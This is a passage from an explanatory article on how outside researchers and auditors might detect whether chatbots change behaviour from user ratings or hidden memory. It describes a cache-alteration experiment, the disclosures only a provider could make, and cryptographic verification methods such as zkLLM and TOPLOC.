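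$$\Delta m = m(\text{altered cache}) - m(\text{ordinary cache}) \qquad m = \log p_{\text{altered zone}} - \log p_{\text{other zone}}$$

In five of the seven models, a more positive pattern reliably made the model more likely to choose that zone. This isn't evidence of a reward-driven state across sessions, because the researchers inserted the pattern themselves and it lasted only as long as the cache. But the same method would work for a memory store. A researcher could keep every saved text identical, change only the suspected state, such as a MemRL value, and check whether the model's choices change.

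### What only the provider can show

An outsider can show that a chatbot's behaviour changed, that the change lasted and, with enough user accounts, that ratings caused it. It is much harder to show where in the system the change occurred, because hidden notes, user-specific weights and an undisclosed router can all produce the same answers. When Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues asked four providers about suspected changes, two said they couldn't share details and two didn't reply.

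To settle the question, a provider would have to disclose:

- a hash of all the weights behind each answer, including adapters and the router
- the full context for each answer, including any notes that the user can't normally see
- which ratings went into which training run, and when the resulting checkpoint went into service
- which accounts received experimental versions
- a comparison between checkpoints trained with and without the ratings.

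The full context could contain private information, but the company could show it to the account's user. The hashes would be harder to verify, since a provider could publish one hash and run different weights. Cryptographic methods can prove that an answer came from a particular model, but one of them, zkLLM, takes several minutes to produce a proof for a model with 13 billion weights. Another method, TOPLOC, needs less computation, but it also requires the provider's cooperation.

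A company could instead give an auditor a private copy of the whole service, including its training software. The auditor could run the two-format experiment there, rewarding lists in every account. Because nobody else's ratings would be in the training data, even an effect on the shared weights might be large enough to measure.
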